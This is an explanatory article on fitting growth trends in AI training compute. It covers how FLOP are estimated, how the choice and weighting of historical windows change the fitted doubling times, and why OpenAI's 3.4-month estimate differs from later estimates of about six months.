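# Choosing and weighting historical eras when fitting AI compute and hardware trends

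## How a growth rate is fitted and why the period matters

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, and compute is easier to measure than most other inputs to AI progress, so forecasts of AI often begin with a forecast of compute.

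A compute forecast usually takes a growth rate from past data and carries it forward. The rate depends on which years and systems the forecaster includes and how much weight the older ones get. *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, OpenAI, 2018) found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, while *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a doubling time of about six months. Over five years, the first rate gives 60/3.4 = 17.6 doublings, which multiply compute by about 205,000. The second gives ten doublings, which multiply it by about 1,000, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 200.

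### Estimating training compute

Papers often leave the number out, so many of the figures behind these trends are estimates. Researchers make them in two ways.

One way is to count operations. In a forward pass the network turns an example into an output, which takes roughly two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network, costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because each layer needs two sets of gradients: one for its weights and one for its input. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps databases of AI systems) puts the two together:

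training compute ≈ 3 × operations per forward pass × number of examples × passes over the data

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run reaches. It is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

OpenAI estimated the training compute of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people treat as the start of the deep learning boom, both by counting operations and from hardware use. AlexNet made 90 passes over 1.2 million images, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Doubling for the two operations in each step and tripling to include the backward pass gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from these rounded inputs; OpenAI's own count is 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The hardware estimate is 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, based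 on five to six days of training on two graphics chips, each with a peak of about 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 33 per cent. In OpenAI's unit, the petaflop/s-day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), its count is 0.0054 and its hardware estimate is 0.0058.

Agreement that close is unusual. For Neural Architecture Search, a Google system that designs other networks, the same two methods gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two to three, and Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be within a factor of about two. Estimates for poorly documented systems are less certain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, uses three confidence grades, with 90 per cent ranges that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The GPT-4 estimate has the least certain grade because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware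 and training time.

Much of the error in compute estimates comes from the utilisation rate they assume. OpenAI usually assumed 33 per cent for GPUs, and Epoch AI now gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical of large runs. But estimates in the 2022 dataset were often based on 10 per cent, according to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). This choice alone can change an estimate by a factor of three or more.

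Estimates of the same system's training compute occasionally differ widely. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's table of notable models now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 200 times less. Most of the system's compute went into simulated games that generated its training data, so the estimates may differ because only one includes those games.

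### The log-linear fit and its units

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line on a chart of its logarithm against time. A log-linear fit finds that line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × year + error

Ordinary least squares finds the a and b that minimize the sum of squared errors. The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. One OOM is a factor of ten, so compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. A doubling is log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301 OOM, so the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 / b.

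| Slope (OOM a year) | Yearly factor | Doubling time (months) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1.5 | 21 | 7-fold |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 100-fold |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 1,000-fold |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3,200-fold |
| 1.06 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 200,000-fold |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives its trend for frontier language models since 2020 in all three units: 5-fold growth a year, a doubling time of 5.2 months, and 0.7 OOM a year. Converting from a rounded slope can make the doubling time inaccurate. Sevilla and colleagues report 0.2 OOM a year for 1952 to 2010, which converts to a doubling time of 18 months, but the same row of their results gives 21.3 months. The slope before rounding must have been about 0.17.

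Epoch AI recently fitted log compute against time for 428 notable models published since 2010. A model counts as notable if it passes a test of citations, performance, historical importance or use. The fitted growth rate was 4.7-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.3 to 5.2, though the headline figure above the same data is 4.4. Time accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in log compute (R² = 0.60).

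Estimation errors affect the fitted slope less when they are unrelated to the date. If every estimate is double the true value, the line moves up but its slope doesn't change. Errors that change over time can bias the slope. For example, utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with utilisation figures in Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth. At that rate, an analyst who assumed constant utilisation would estimate growth at 4-fold a year when it was really 4.4-fold.

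An error's position in the period also matters, because systems near either end affect the slope most. Suppose 15 systems are spread evenly over five years, with a true slope of 0.6 orders of magnitude per year. If the estimate for the last one is ten times too high, the slope rises by 0.07 and the apparent doubling time drops from 6.0 to 5.4 months. The same mistake among 428 systems over 15 years barely changes the slope. Estimates are often poorest near the ends. OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude for systems from before 2012, and developers of the newest models may disclose very little.

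### What a short window costs

The span of dates that enters a fit is its window. If the errors around the line are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the fitted slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the dates from their average. With ρ systems a year spaced evenly over T years, there are ρT systems, and their average squared distance from the middle is T²/12. So:

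variance of the slope ≈ 12σ² / (ρT³)

Halving the window multiplies the variance of the fitted growth rate by eight. Having half as many systems doubles the variance, and having them closer together in time quadruples it, because the slope of the line is harder to estimate over a shorter span.

The scatter, σ, is large for AI models, and most of it reflects real differences in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is over 20,000 times the figure for VILA-13B, which came out six days later, at 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. An error of a factor of two in the estimates is minor by comparison. The table below assumes a scatter of one OOM, ten systems a year and a true slope of 0.6 OOM a year, or a six-month doubling time.

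| Window | Systems | Standard error of slope (OOM a year) | 95% range for doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 0.035 | 5.4 to 6.8 months |
| 5 years | 50 | 0.098 | 4.6 to 8.9 months |
| 2.5 years | 25 | 0.277 | 3.2 to 64 months |

In real data, too, a short period can leave the growth rate very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. From February 2022, the central estimate is almost the same, at 4.4-fold, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8, equivalent to doubling times of about 20 months and 3.4 months. A forecaster with data from only the shorter period could not have rejected OpenAI's rate, and could barely have rejected the rate from before 2010.

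On a log scale, the second interval is between nine and ten times as wide as the first. The formula predicts a ratio of 16 if the number of systems per year is constant. The actual ratio is smaller because the database has many more systems from recent years (Epoch AI's table has five models from 2010 and dozens from 2022).

### What a long window risks

A longer history gives the fit more data, but it may include years when compute grew at a different rate. Suppose the growth rate changes at some date, with no jump in level, and a forecaster fits one line to the whole period. If the data are evenly spaced, the fitted slope is on average a weighted average of the old and new slopes. Growth in the middle of the window has the most influence on the fitted slope, and growth at the edges has almost none. If the old era fills a fraction f of the window, the old slope gets a weight of 3f² − 2f³.

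Sevilla and colleagues found growth rates close to 0.17 OOM a year before 2010 and 0.6 after. Fitting a single trend to a 20-year window centred on the change gives each slope a weight of one half. The fitted rate is then 0.385 OOM a year, a doubling time of 9.4 months, which is wrong for both eras. If the old era fills only a tenth of the window, its slope has a weight of under 3 per cent, and the fitted doubling time is 6.1 months, compared with 6.0 for the new era alone.

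A little data from before the change can therefore reduce the error. Take the same two slopes, with ten systems a year, a scatter of one OOM and five years since the change. If the forecaster uses only those five years, the typical error of the slope (the square root of bias squared plus variance) is 0.098 OOM a year. Including one earlier year lowers it to 0.081, but including two raises it to 0.104, and including five raises it to 0.218.

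The econometricians Pesaran and Timmermann showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006) that the best forecast from a regression can use data from before a break, even though those data bias it. According to *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, the best window depends partly on the size of the break and how long ago it happened. Forecasters seldom know either precisely, especially just after a break, when there is little new data to measure it with. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) says that "no fully satisfactory procedure seems to be available" for choosing a window or a set of weights in advance.

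Shortening the fitting period also increases the variance of a growth rate more than that of an average. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 observations on each side of a break, where the aim is to estimate the current average. Using all 500 misses the new average by about half the difference between the two eras' averages. Dropping the first 250 removes that error but doubles the variance, if the scatter is the same in both eras. The same cut multiplies the variance of a fitted slope by eight, so habits from fields that forecast averages will tend to make compute windows too short.

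### What the interval leaves out

Many published intervals for compute growth come from a bootstrap. The analyst draws systems at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the old one, so some systems appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits the line, repeats this many times and reports the range that contains most of the slopes. Sevilla and colleagues did this 1,000 times, and also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for estimation error. For all models from 2010 to 2022, except a few with unusually low compute, the median doubling time was 5.6 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months.

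All 1,000 of those datasets cover the same dates, so the interval shows how far the slope might move with a different sample of systems from that period, but not how far it might move with a different period. Epoch AI's results for frontier models, which it defines as models in the top ten by training compute at release, show how large the effect of the period can be. From 2010 to May 2024, the training compute of these models grew 5.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.9 to 5.7. With the data cut off at June 2020, the rate was 6.9-fold (5.9 to 8.0). The intervals do not overlap, although both fits use the same definition and the longer period contains the shorter one. Over five years, the first rate gives growth of about 4,000-fold and the second nearly 16,000-fold. For notable models, the earlier cut-off lowered the annual rate instead, from 4.1-fold to 3.2-fold.

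A simple bootstrap also treats every row as a separate piece of evidence. Epoch AI's table has three versions of NVIDIA's NVLM 72B with the same date and compute, but together they provide little more information about the trend than one would.

Checking the choice of period takes a separate step, such as refitting the trend with different start dates. Epoch AI did this in its breakdown of compute growth, in addition to running a bootstrap with 500 resamples. Starting in 2017, 2018 or 2019 made little difference, except that hardware speed grew 1.6-fold a year from 2017 and 1.4-fold from 2018. However, those start years are close together and all fall well after the pace of growth changed around 2010, so the results may not hold for much earlier start dates.

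A forecaster who suspects that an older era grew at a different rate has three broad options. The first is to cut off the old data, which removes the bias they introduce but increases the variance of the estimate. The second is to discount the old data by giving them less weight, for instance by letting their influence fade with age or by turning the older era into a prior. The third is to model the break by keeping all the data at full weight and letting the line change slope or level at some date, which the forecaster then has to find.

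## Why one study found 3.4 months and another about six

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time comes from fifteen AI systems. OpenAI chose well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough information to estimate that compute. The earliest date from 2012, and the latest are DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, described in October and December 2017. Sevilla and colleagues used 93 systems from AlexNet to February 2022, including many with more ordinary amounts of compute. Although the studies differ in the number and kind of systems, most of the gap comes from the difference in their last dates.

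### OpenAI's fifteen systems

OpenAI originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which the forecasting research group AI Impacts put online the day after OpenAI's post, quotes that figure and an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip. OpenAI later changed the two figures to 3.4 months and two years. The fitted line probably stayed the same, since the original chart caption, which AI Impacts copied, already gave its doubling time as 3.43 months.

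Using just two of the fifteen systems gives almost the same doubling time. Training compute grew 300,000-fold in the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which is 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months.

A refit shows how much the rate depends on a few systems. OpenAI's page gives compute figures for eleven of the fifteen systems, and AlphaGo Zero's can be calculated from the 300,000-fold increase. A log-linear fit to these twelve, with each system dated by its first paper, gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. The table shows how the doubling time changes when the data change.

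| Systems in the fit | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 3.3 |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 3.6 to 3.7 |
| Without DQN | 3.6 |
| Without either | 4.1 |
| AlphaGo Zero at Epoch AI's current estimate | 3.9 |
| Only the eight systems up to December 2015 | 5.6 |

DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing network of 2013, is an odd inclusion in a list of compute-heavy systems, because OpenAI estimated that it used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, 200 times less than AlexNet a year earlier. A very low point near the start of the period and a very high one at the end both make the trend line steeper. Some of the late estimates are also rough. OpenAI multiplied its figure for Google's Neural Machine Translation system by 32 to account for a production version trained on much more data. Without that adjustment, the doubling time for the twelve systems is 3.5 months.

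OpenAI gave no interval for its growth rate. Applying the usual formula to the twelve systems gives a 95 per cent range of 2.3 to 5.4 months for the doubling time, so five months was compatible with OpenAI's estimates even before anyone collected more data.

The last row of the table matters most for choosing a period. On OpenAI's figures, compute doubled every 5.6 months up to the end of 2015, although eight systems are too few to measure that rate well. Adding the four systems from 2016 and 2017 shortens the doubling time to 3.3 months. OpenAI's account of the hardware suggests why. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips (GPUs). From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Then new methods, such as much larger batches of training examples and automated searches over network designs, made it worthwhile to use many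 more chips at once, and faster specialised chips arrived at about the same time. If that account is right, the fitted line covers a period of moderate growth and a jump at the end.

OpenAI also listed six important results that had used little compute, but left them out of the fit. One was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017, about 18,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero four months later. Adding all six to the twelve systems in the fit, and treating upper limits as estimates, still gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. The Transformer lowers the late part of the line, but the other five date from 2013 and 2014 and lower the early part too.

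In 2019 OpenAI added older systems to its analysis, going back to the perceptron of 1959, a very early neural network. It found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and that the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, had little effect on the trend. OpenAI fitted the two eras separately, so the slower growth before 2012 did not affect the 3.4-month doubling time.

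### Later systems fell below the line

Over the next few years, training compute grew more slowly than the 3.4-month doubling time implied. *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) added other systems to OpenAI's, for a total of 57 from 1957 to 2021. It found a doubling time of 18.0 months before 2012 and 6.2 months after. A single trend line fitted to the whole period gave 11.5 months, which describes neither era. But from AlexNet to AlphaZero, the period OpenAI had studied, the doubling time was 3.6 months.

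Of Heim's 45 systems from 2012 onwards, 28 came out after OpenAI's analysis. The other 17 cover the earlier period, only two more than OpenAI had. Adding three and a half years to nearly the same early data lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 to 6.2 months. Heim was more cautious when a reader asked about the gap in the comments under his summary post, attributing it to a mixture of different inclusion criteria and an actual slowdown.

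Only three of the newer systems in Heim's data used more compute than AlphaGo Zero: DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, Google's chatbot Meena and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Earlier in 2021, Alex Lyzhov had argued that growth stalled soon after OpenAI published its trend. Sevilla and colleagues report his finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive model of 2017. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown 550-fold in the 31 months between them.

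Lyzhov's comparison implies a doubling time of well over two years, but this estimate is as unreliable as the 3.4 months because both depend on AlphaGo Zero. That system used far more compute than most others of its time, so it makes growth look too fast when it ends a series and too slow when it starts one.

Other forecasters kept using OpenAI's rate. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the 3.4-month trend to see when it would become impossible to sustain. If the price of compute stayed constant, the cost of training the largest model would exceed US GDP in June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, this would happen in May 2027 instead. They concluded that the trend would have to break within two or three years, and perhaps already had.

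Lohn and Musser's own figures supported the second possibility. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but they calculated that GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with 20,000 on the trend line. That put it two and a half doublings, or about eight months, behind. They estimated that a trillion-parameter model would need 42,000 petaflop/s-days, so one released in October 2021 would have been a year behind the line.

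The growth rate affects the forecast much more than being eight months behind does. If the projection starts from GPT-3's actual compute, at the price Lohn and Musser used, the cost passes US GDP in early 2027 with a 3.4-month doubling time and in 2032 with a six-month one. Both projections support the conclusion that such growth must end, but a policymaker would have five more years under the slower one.

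Sevilla and colleagues wrote that many analyses based on OpenAI's trend were biased towards fast growth by roughly a factor of two. That factor is right for the doubling time, but the error in projected compute is much larger.

### Refitting the same period

To find the source of the disagreement, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own data over OpenAI's period, the years after it, and both together. They also repeated the fits with "large-scale" models separated from the rest. These models used exceptionally high compute for their date. The team first picked them out by eye and then defined them with a statistical threshold.

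| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Fitted compute, start to end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 1 × 10¹⁶ to 1 × 10²¹ |
| Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | Regular-scale | 24 | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 1 × 10²⁰ |
| Sept 2015 to Dec 2017 | Large-scale | 7 | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²³ |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1 × 10²³ |
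| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | Regular-scale | 47 | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 2 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²² |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | Large-scale | 15 | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) | 1 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ |
| Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² |
| Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²² |
| Sept 2015 to Feb 2022 | Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) | 4 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²³ |

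Fitting the same period with twice as many systems as OpenAI used gives a doubling time of 3.7 months instead of 3.4. Extending the period to February 2022 gives 5.7 months. Doubling times of 3.4, 3.7 and 5.7 months correspond to slopes of 1.06, 0.98 and 0.63 orders of magnitude a year. So changing the dataset accounts for about a fifth of the gap in slope, and adding the later years accounts for the rest.

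The interval for the doubling time over OpenAI's period is 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the later estimate of about six months. An analyst with data on all 31 systems at the start of 2018 would have had a central estimate close to OpenAI's, but could not have ruled out a six-month doubling time.

The start date made almost no difference, although there is separate evidence for placing the start of the deep learning era in 2010. The doubling time for all models is 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022 and 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. Starting in 2010 instead of 2012 adds only seven systems to the 91 already in the fit. Even if compute had grown at the slow pre-2010 rate during those two years, that rate would have a weight of only about 7 per cent in a twelve-year fit.

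Sevilla and colleagues date AlphaZero, the end of OpenAI's period, to December 2018 in their text but December 2017 in their table. The table must be right, because OpenAI's chart already included AlphaZero in May 2018. DeepMind released a preprint in December 2017, and the journal version followed a year later. The last row of the published table has a start date of December 2017, but the large-scale series begins with AlphaGo Fan, a Go program from September 2015.

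The starting level of 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the early large-scale models cannot be right either. At one doubling every 3.0 months, compute grows about 500-fold in 27 months, so a line that ends at 3 × 10²³ FLOP should begin near 6 × 10²⁰. The published figure is close to the line's value in September 2012, so someone may have extended the line back to AlexNet by mistake.

### A slowdown or a mixture

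Sevilla and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that training compute followed a single trend that slowed, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. OpenAI's data covered only the faster period. The second is that OpenAI mixed two groups of models. Around late 2015, a few companies began training models far above the existing trend, while regular-scale models kept growing at much the same pace, doubling every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after it. OpenAI fitted one line to a series that began with regular-scale models and ended with the much larger ones, so its slope included the jump between the two groups.

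The team prefers the mixture for two reasons. They think a separate large-scale trend better predicts what happened after 2017, when the single trend did not continue, as Lyzhov had found. They also think a sharp change in funding explains the large-scale models. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, far more than earlier trends would have predicted.

Neither reason is decisive. Lyzhov's finding is evidence against a single trend with a constant growth rate, but a single trend that slowed would also explain it. The spending estimates suggest that AlphaGo Zero was unusual, but later estimates fall from $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 to $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. This decline looks more like a few exceptional projects than a new trend with its own steady growth.

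An explanation based on the mix of regular-scale and large-scale models must also include a slowdown among the large ones. Their training compute doubled every 3.0 months up to AlphaZero and every 8.7 months afterwards, and the intervals around these estimates do not overlap. The evidence for a slowdown among all models is much weaker, because the doubling times are 3.7 and 4.5 months and their intervals overlap almost completely. Separating the groups therefore gives a steadier trend for regular-scale models and a sharper change for large-scale ones, although the early large-scale rate comes from only seven systems.

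Sevilla and colleagues say that either the longer period or the separation of large-scale models is enough to explain the difference between the studies. The central estimates support this only for the longer period. Separating the large-scale models within OpenAI's period lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which closes about half of the gap in slope. Over the whole period, the doubling time is 5.7 months with or without the large-scale models.

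### Two fast periods and a slower whole

Compute doubled every 3.7 months in the earlier period and every 4.5 months in the later one, yet a single line fitted through both has a doubling time of 5.7 months. This is strange because an average of the two rates should lie between them.

The rest of the explanation is a drop in level between the two periods. The fitted line for the earlier period ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the line for the later period starts in the same month at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a factor of 20 lower. A single line fitted to both periods cannot drop partway, so it has to be flatter to pass through both sets of data.

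The effect is easy to see from the middle of each period.

| Fitted line | Start (FLOP) | Middle (FLOP) | End (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁸, spring 2015 | 10²¹ |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹, January 2020 | 10²³ |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022, if there had been no drop | 10²¹ | 4 × 10²², January 2020 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

Between the two midpoints, compute grows about 700-fold in 56 months, which is 9.5 doublings, or one every 6.0 months. Growth within each period is faster than this. If the later line had started where the earlier one ended, compute would have grown about 14,000-fold, doubling every 4.1 months.

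A line fitted through all the data depends more on the difference between the two periods' midpoints than on the slopes within the periods. If 31 systems are spread evenly over the earlier period and 62 over the later one, the difference between midpoints has about three-quarters of the weight. The joint fit then gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, compared with 4.1 months without the drop. The published figure of 5.7 months is slightly longer, probably because the real systems are not evenly spaced and the published levels are rounded.

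The general rule is simple when the data are evenly spaced. If the level drops by d orders of magnitude at a fraction f of the way through a window of T years, the fitted slope falls by:

6 × f × (1 − f) × d / T

Here d is 1.3, f is 0.56 and T is 9.4, so the drop lowers the slope by about 0.2 OOM a year. The effect is largest when the drop is in the middle of the window. A change in the mix of systems can therefore alter the fitted growth rate as much as a real change in growth would, even if growth within each period stays the same.

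The apparent twentyfold drop in compute in December 2017 comes partly from where the analysts divided the data, and is unlikely to reflect a real cut by AI developers. AlphaGo Master, a stronger version of DeepMind's Go program, and AlphaGo Zero both appeared in 2017 and used far more compute than almost any other system. Dividing a series just after a peak like this tends to make the trend in both parts steeper than in the whole, because the first part ends high and the second starts low.

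Other results in the same paper support this reading. When Sevilla and colleagues divided their data at 2016 instead, the doubling time was 5.3 months before the cut and 6.7 after it, compared with 5.6 for the whole period. The fitted level rises about threefold at that boundary. OpenAI's own estimates appear to show exceptionally fast growth when the series runs to December 2017, but they give a doubling time of 5.6 months when it stops at the end of 2015, close to the 5.3 months that Sevilla and colleagues found before 2016.

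A slowdown from 3.7 to 4.5 months could only have lengthened the joint doubling time to about 4.1 months. Most of the increase to 5.7 months came from the drop in level, which the slowdown explanation leaves out. The mixture explanation accounts for more of the drop, because removing the large-scale models reduces it from a factor of 20 to a factor of five. The remaining drop is why the compute of regular-scale models doubled every 4.5 and 4.2 months in the two periods but every 5.7 months overall.

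The large-scale group shows the same pattern. Its fitted level falls from 3 × 10²³ to 10²² at the end of 2017, and its overall doubling time, 10.7 months, is longer than that of either part. Its membership also changed slightly, from 22 systems across the two parts to 19 in the joint fit.

Forecasters risk overestimating compute if they combine the growth rates from separate periods but ignore the fitted levels. Starting from 10¹⁶ FLOP in September 2012 and applying a doubling time of 3.7 months, then 4.5 months, gives a figure for February 2022 that is more than 20 times the fitted level. The 5.7-month doubling time better summarizes how much typical compute rose over the decade, even though neither part of the series grew at that rate when split at AlphaZero.

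### Slower growth at the frontier

With three times as many compute estimates as in its 2022 paper, Epoch AI later found stronger evidence of a slowdown among the largest models. It replaced the old large-scale category with its top-ten definition of frontier models. For those models, a trend that changes around 2018 fits much better than a constant one. After the change, compute grew 4.2-fold a year, doubling every 5.8 months. For notable models as a whole, a trend with a change of pace did not fit reliably better than a constant one. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a one-page account of a follow-up study by Lohn, likewise describes steep growth in compute for the largest models through most of the 2010s and slower growth since.

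The slowdown explanation has gained support for frontier models, while the broader set of models still seems to follow one steady trend. The estimates also depend on the two AlphaGo systems, which Epoch AI left out of its preferred fit as outliers. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year, a doubling time of 7.0 months, and makes the growth before their release look faster.

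Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that developers before 2018 were catching up with what existing hardware allowed. Their experiments had been small for the computing power available, so they could expand quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. If so, OpenAI measured the growth rate during a catch-up that was nearly over by the time it published.

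## Deciding which systems belong to one trend

A change in the mix of systems can look like a change in growth. Suppose a dataset contains ordinary models and large ones that use 100 times as much compute, and compute grows by a steady 0.6 OOM a year in both groups. If the share of large models rises from 10 to 50 per cent over five years, average log compute rises by an extra 0.8 OOM. The doubling time appears to drop from 6.0 to 4.8 months, then returns to 6.0 once the share stops rising. A forecaster who chose the dates before deciding which systems belong together could easily mistake those five years for a new era.

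In Epoch AI's table of notable models, 15 of the 18 from 2010 to 2012 are vision systems, while 21 of the 22 from 2025 handle language. Moving the start date can't make these two groups comparable, so the forecaster has to decide which systems are relevant to the question before choosing the years.

### What each group of models can forecast

Epoch AI estimated all but one of the growth rates below, for periods ending in May 2024. The other is Sevilla and colleagues' estimate for 2016 to 2022, which covers record-setters, meaning models that used more compute than any before them.

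| Group | Start | Growth a year | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1-fold | How much compute will a typical prominent model use? |
| Record-setters | 2016 | 2.7-fold | When will some model pass a given level? |
| Frontier models (running top ten) | 2010 | 5.3-fold | How much will the leading models use? |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5-fold | How fast is compute rising across language modelling? |
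| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 | 5.3-fold | How large will OpenAI's next big model be? |

The trend for all notable models predicts individual models poorly. Epoch AI repeatedly fitted a line to nine-tenths of the data and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was about 1.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of more than 60) for notable models, but only 0.9 for frontier models. Part of this difference is automatic, because the top-ten rule removes the small models that lie furthest below the line.

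Record-setting models, by contrast, are very few, and one extreme project can keep later models out of the series for years. Sevilla and colleagues therefore advise against fitting trends to record-setters.

A single company's series is also short, which makes its growth rate uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for OpenAI runs from 2.5-fold to 10.2-fold a year. Fitting only its five flagship GPT models gives 10.9-fold a year, with an interval of 4.0 to 62.6. In Epoch AI's table, compute grew about 135-fold a year from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the 10.9-fold average doesn't match the rate in either period.

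A company's compute can also grow faster than the industry's for a while if the company takes a larger share of the available chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing this, and that total chip production could limit them more directly within a few years.

### The large-scale class and the running top ten

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues identified large-scale models by comparing each model's compute with that of models published within two years of it. They counted a model from 2016 onwards as large-scale if its log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for that group. If log compute followed a bell curve, this would select the top 22 per cent.

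The 0.76 threshold was chosen to match a selection made by eye, so it makes that selection repeatable but isn't independent evidence that two classes exist. The team was not confident in the distinction and named 13 models, including DALL-E and OpenAI Five, that could reasonably go in either class.

Their headline doubling time for large-scale models was about ten months. They also tried two lower thresholds for the period from 2016 to 2022:

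| Threshold (standard deviations) | Large-scale models | Their doubling time in months (95% interval) | Doubling time of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6 to 21.9) | 6.0 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8 to 19.5) | 6.0 |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3 to 22.1) | 6.7 |

The results barely change, although the test covers only looser thresholds. More seriously, the two trends cannot both continue. The fitted line for large-scale models ends in early 2022 at 60 times the level of the line for the rest. With doubling times of 10.3 months for the large models and 6.0 months for the rest, the ordinary models would overtake the large ones in about 2029, which the definition of the classes rules out.

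In 2024, Epoch AI replaced this rule with the running top ten. On the same data up to May 2024, the running top ten gives growth of 5.3-fold a year, while the old rule gives 3.7-fold (3.4 to 4.0). Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about six.

The old rule's cutoff for large-scale models depends on how many small models the database contains. If a set of models averages 10²² FLOP with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the large-scale class begins at 5.8 × 10²² FLOP. Adding an equal number of models that average 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the same spread, lowers the cutoff almost eightfold without changing the top ten.

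This probably explains some of the gap between the two growth rates. Sevilla and colleagues expected a bigger dataset to contain more low-budget experiments, particularly recent ones, which are easier to find. If many of the models added by 2024 were small and recent, they would have lowered the cutoff most in later years and made growth look slower.

Epoch AI also varied the number of models in the running top group from 5 to 20. The growth rate stayed between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year, which compounds to a difference of about 30 per cent over five years. So the exact size of the group matters little to a forecaster who wants to follow the leading models.

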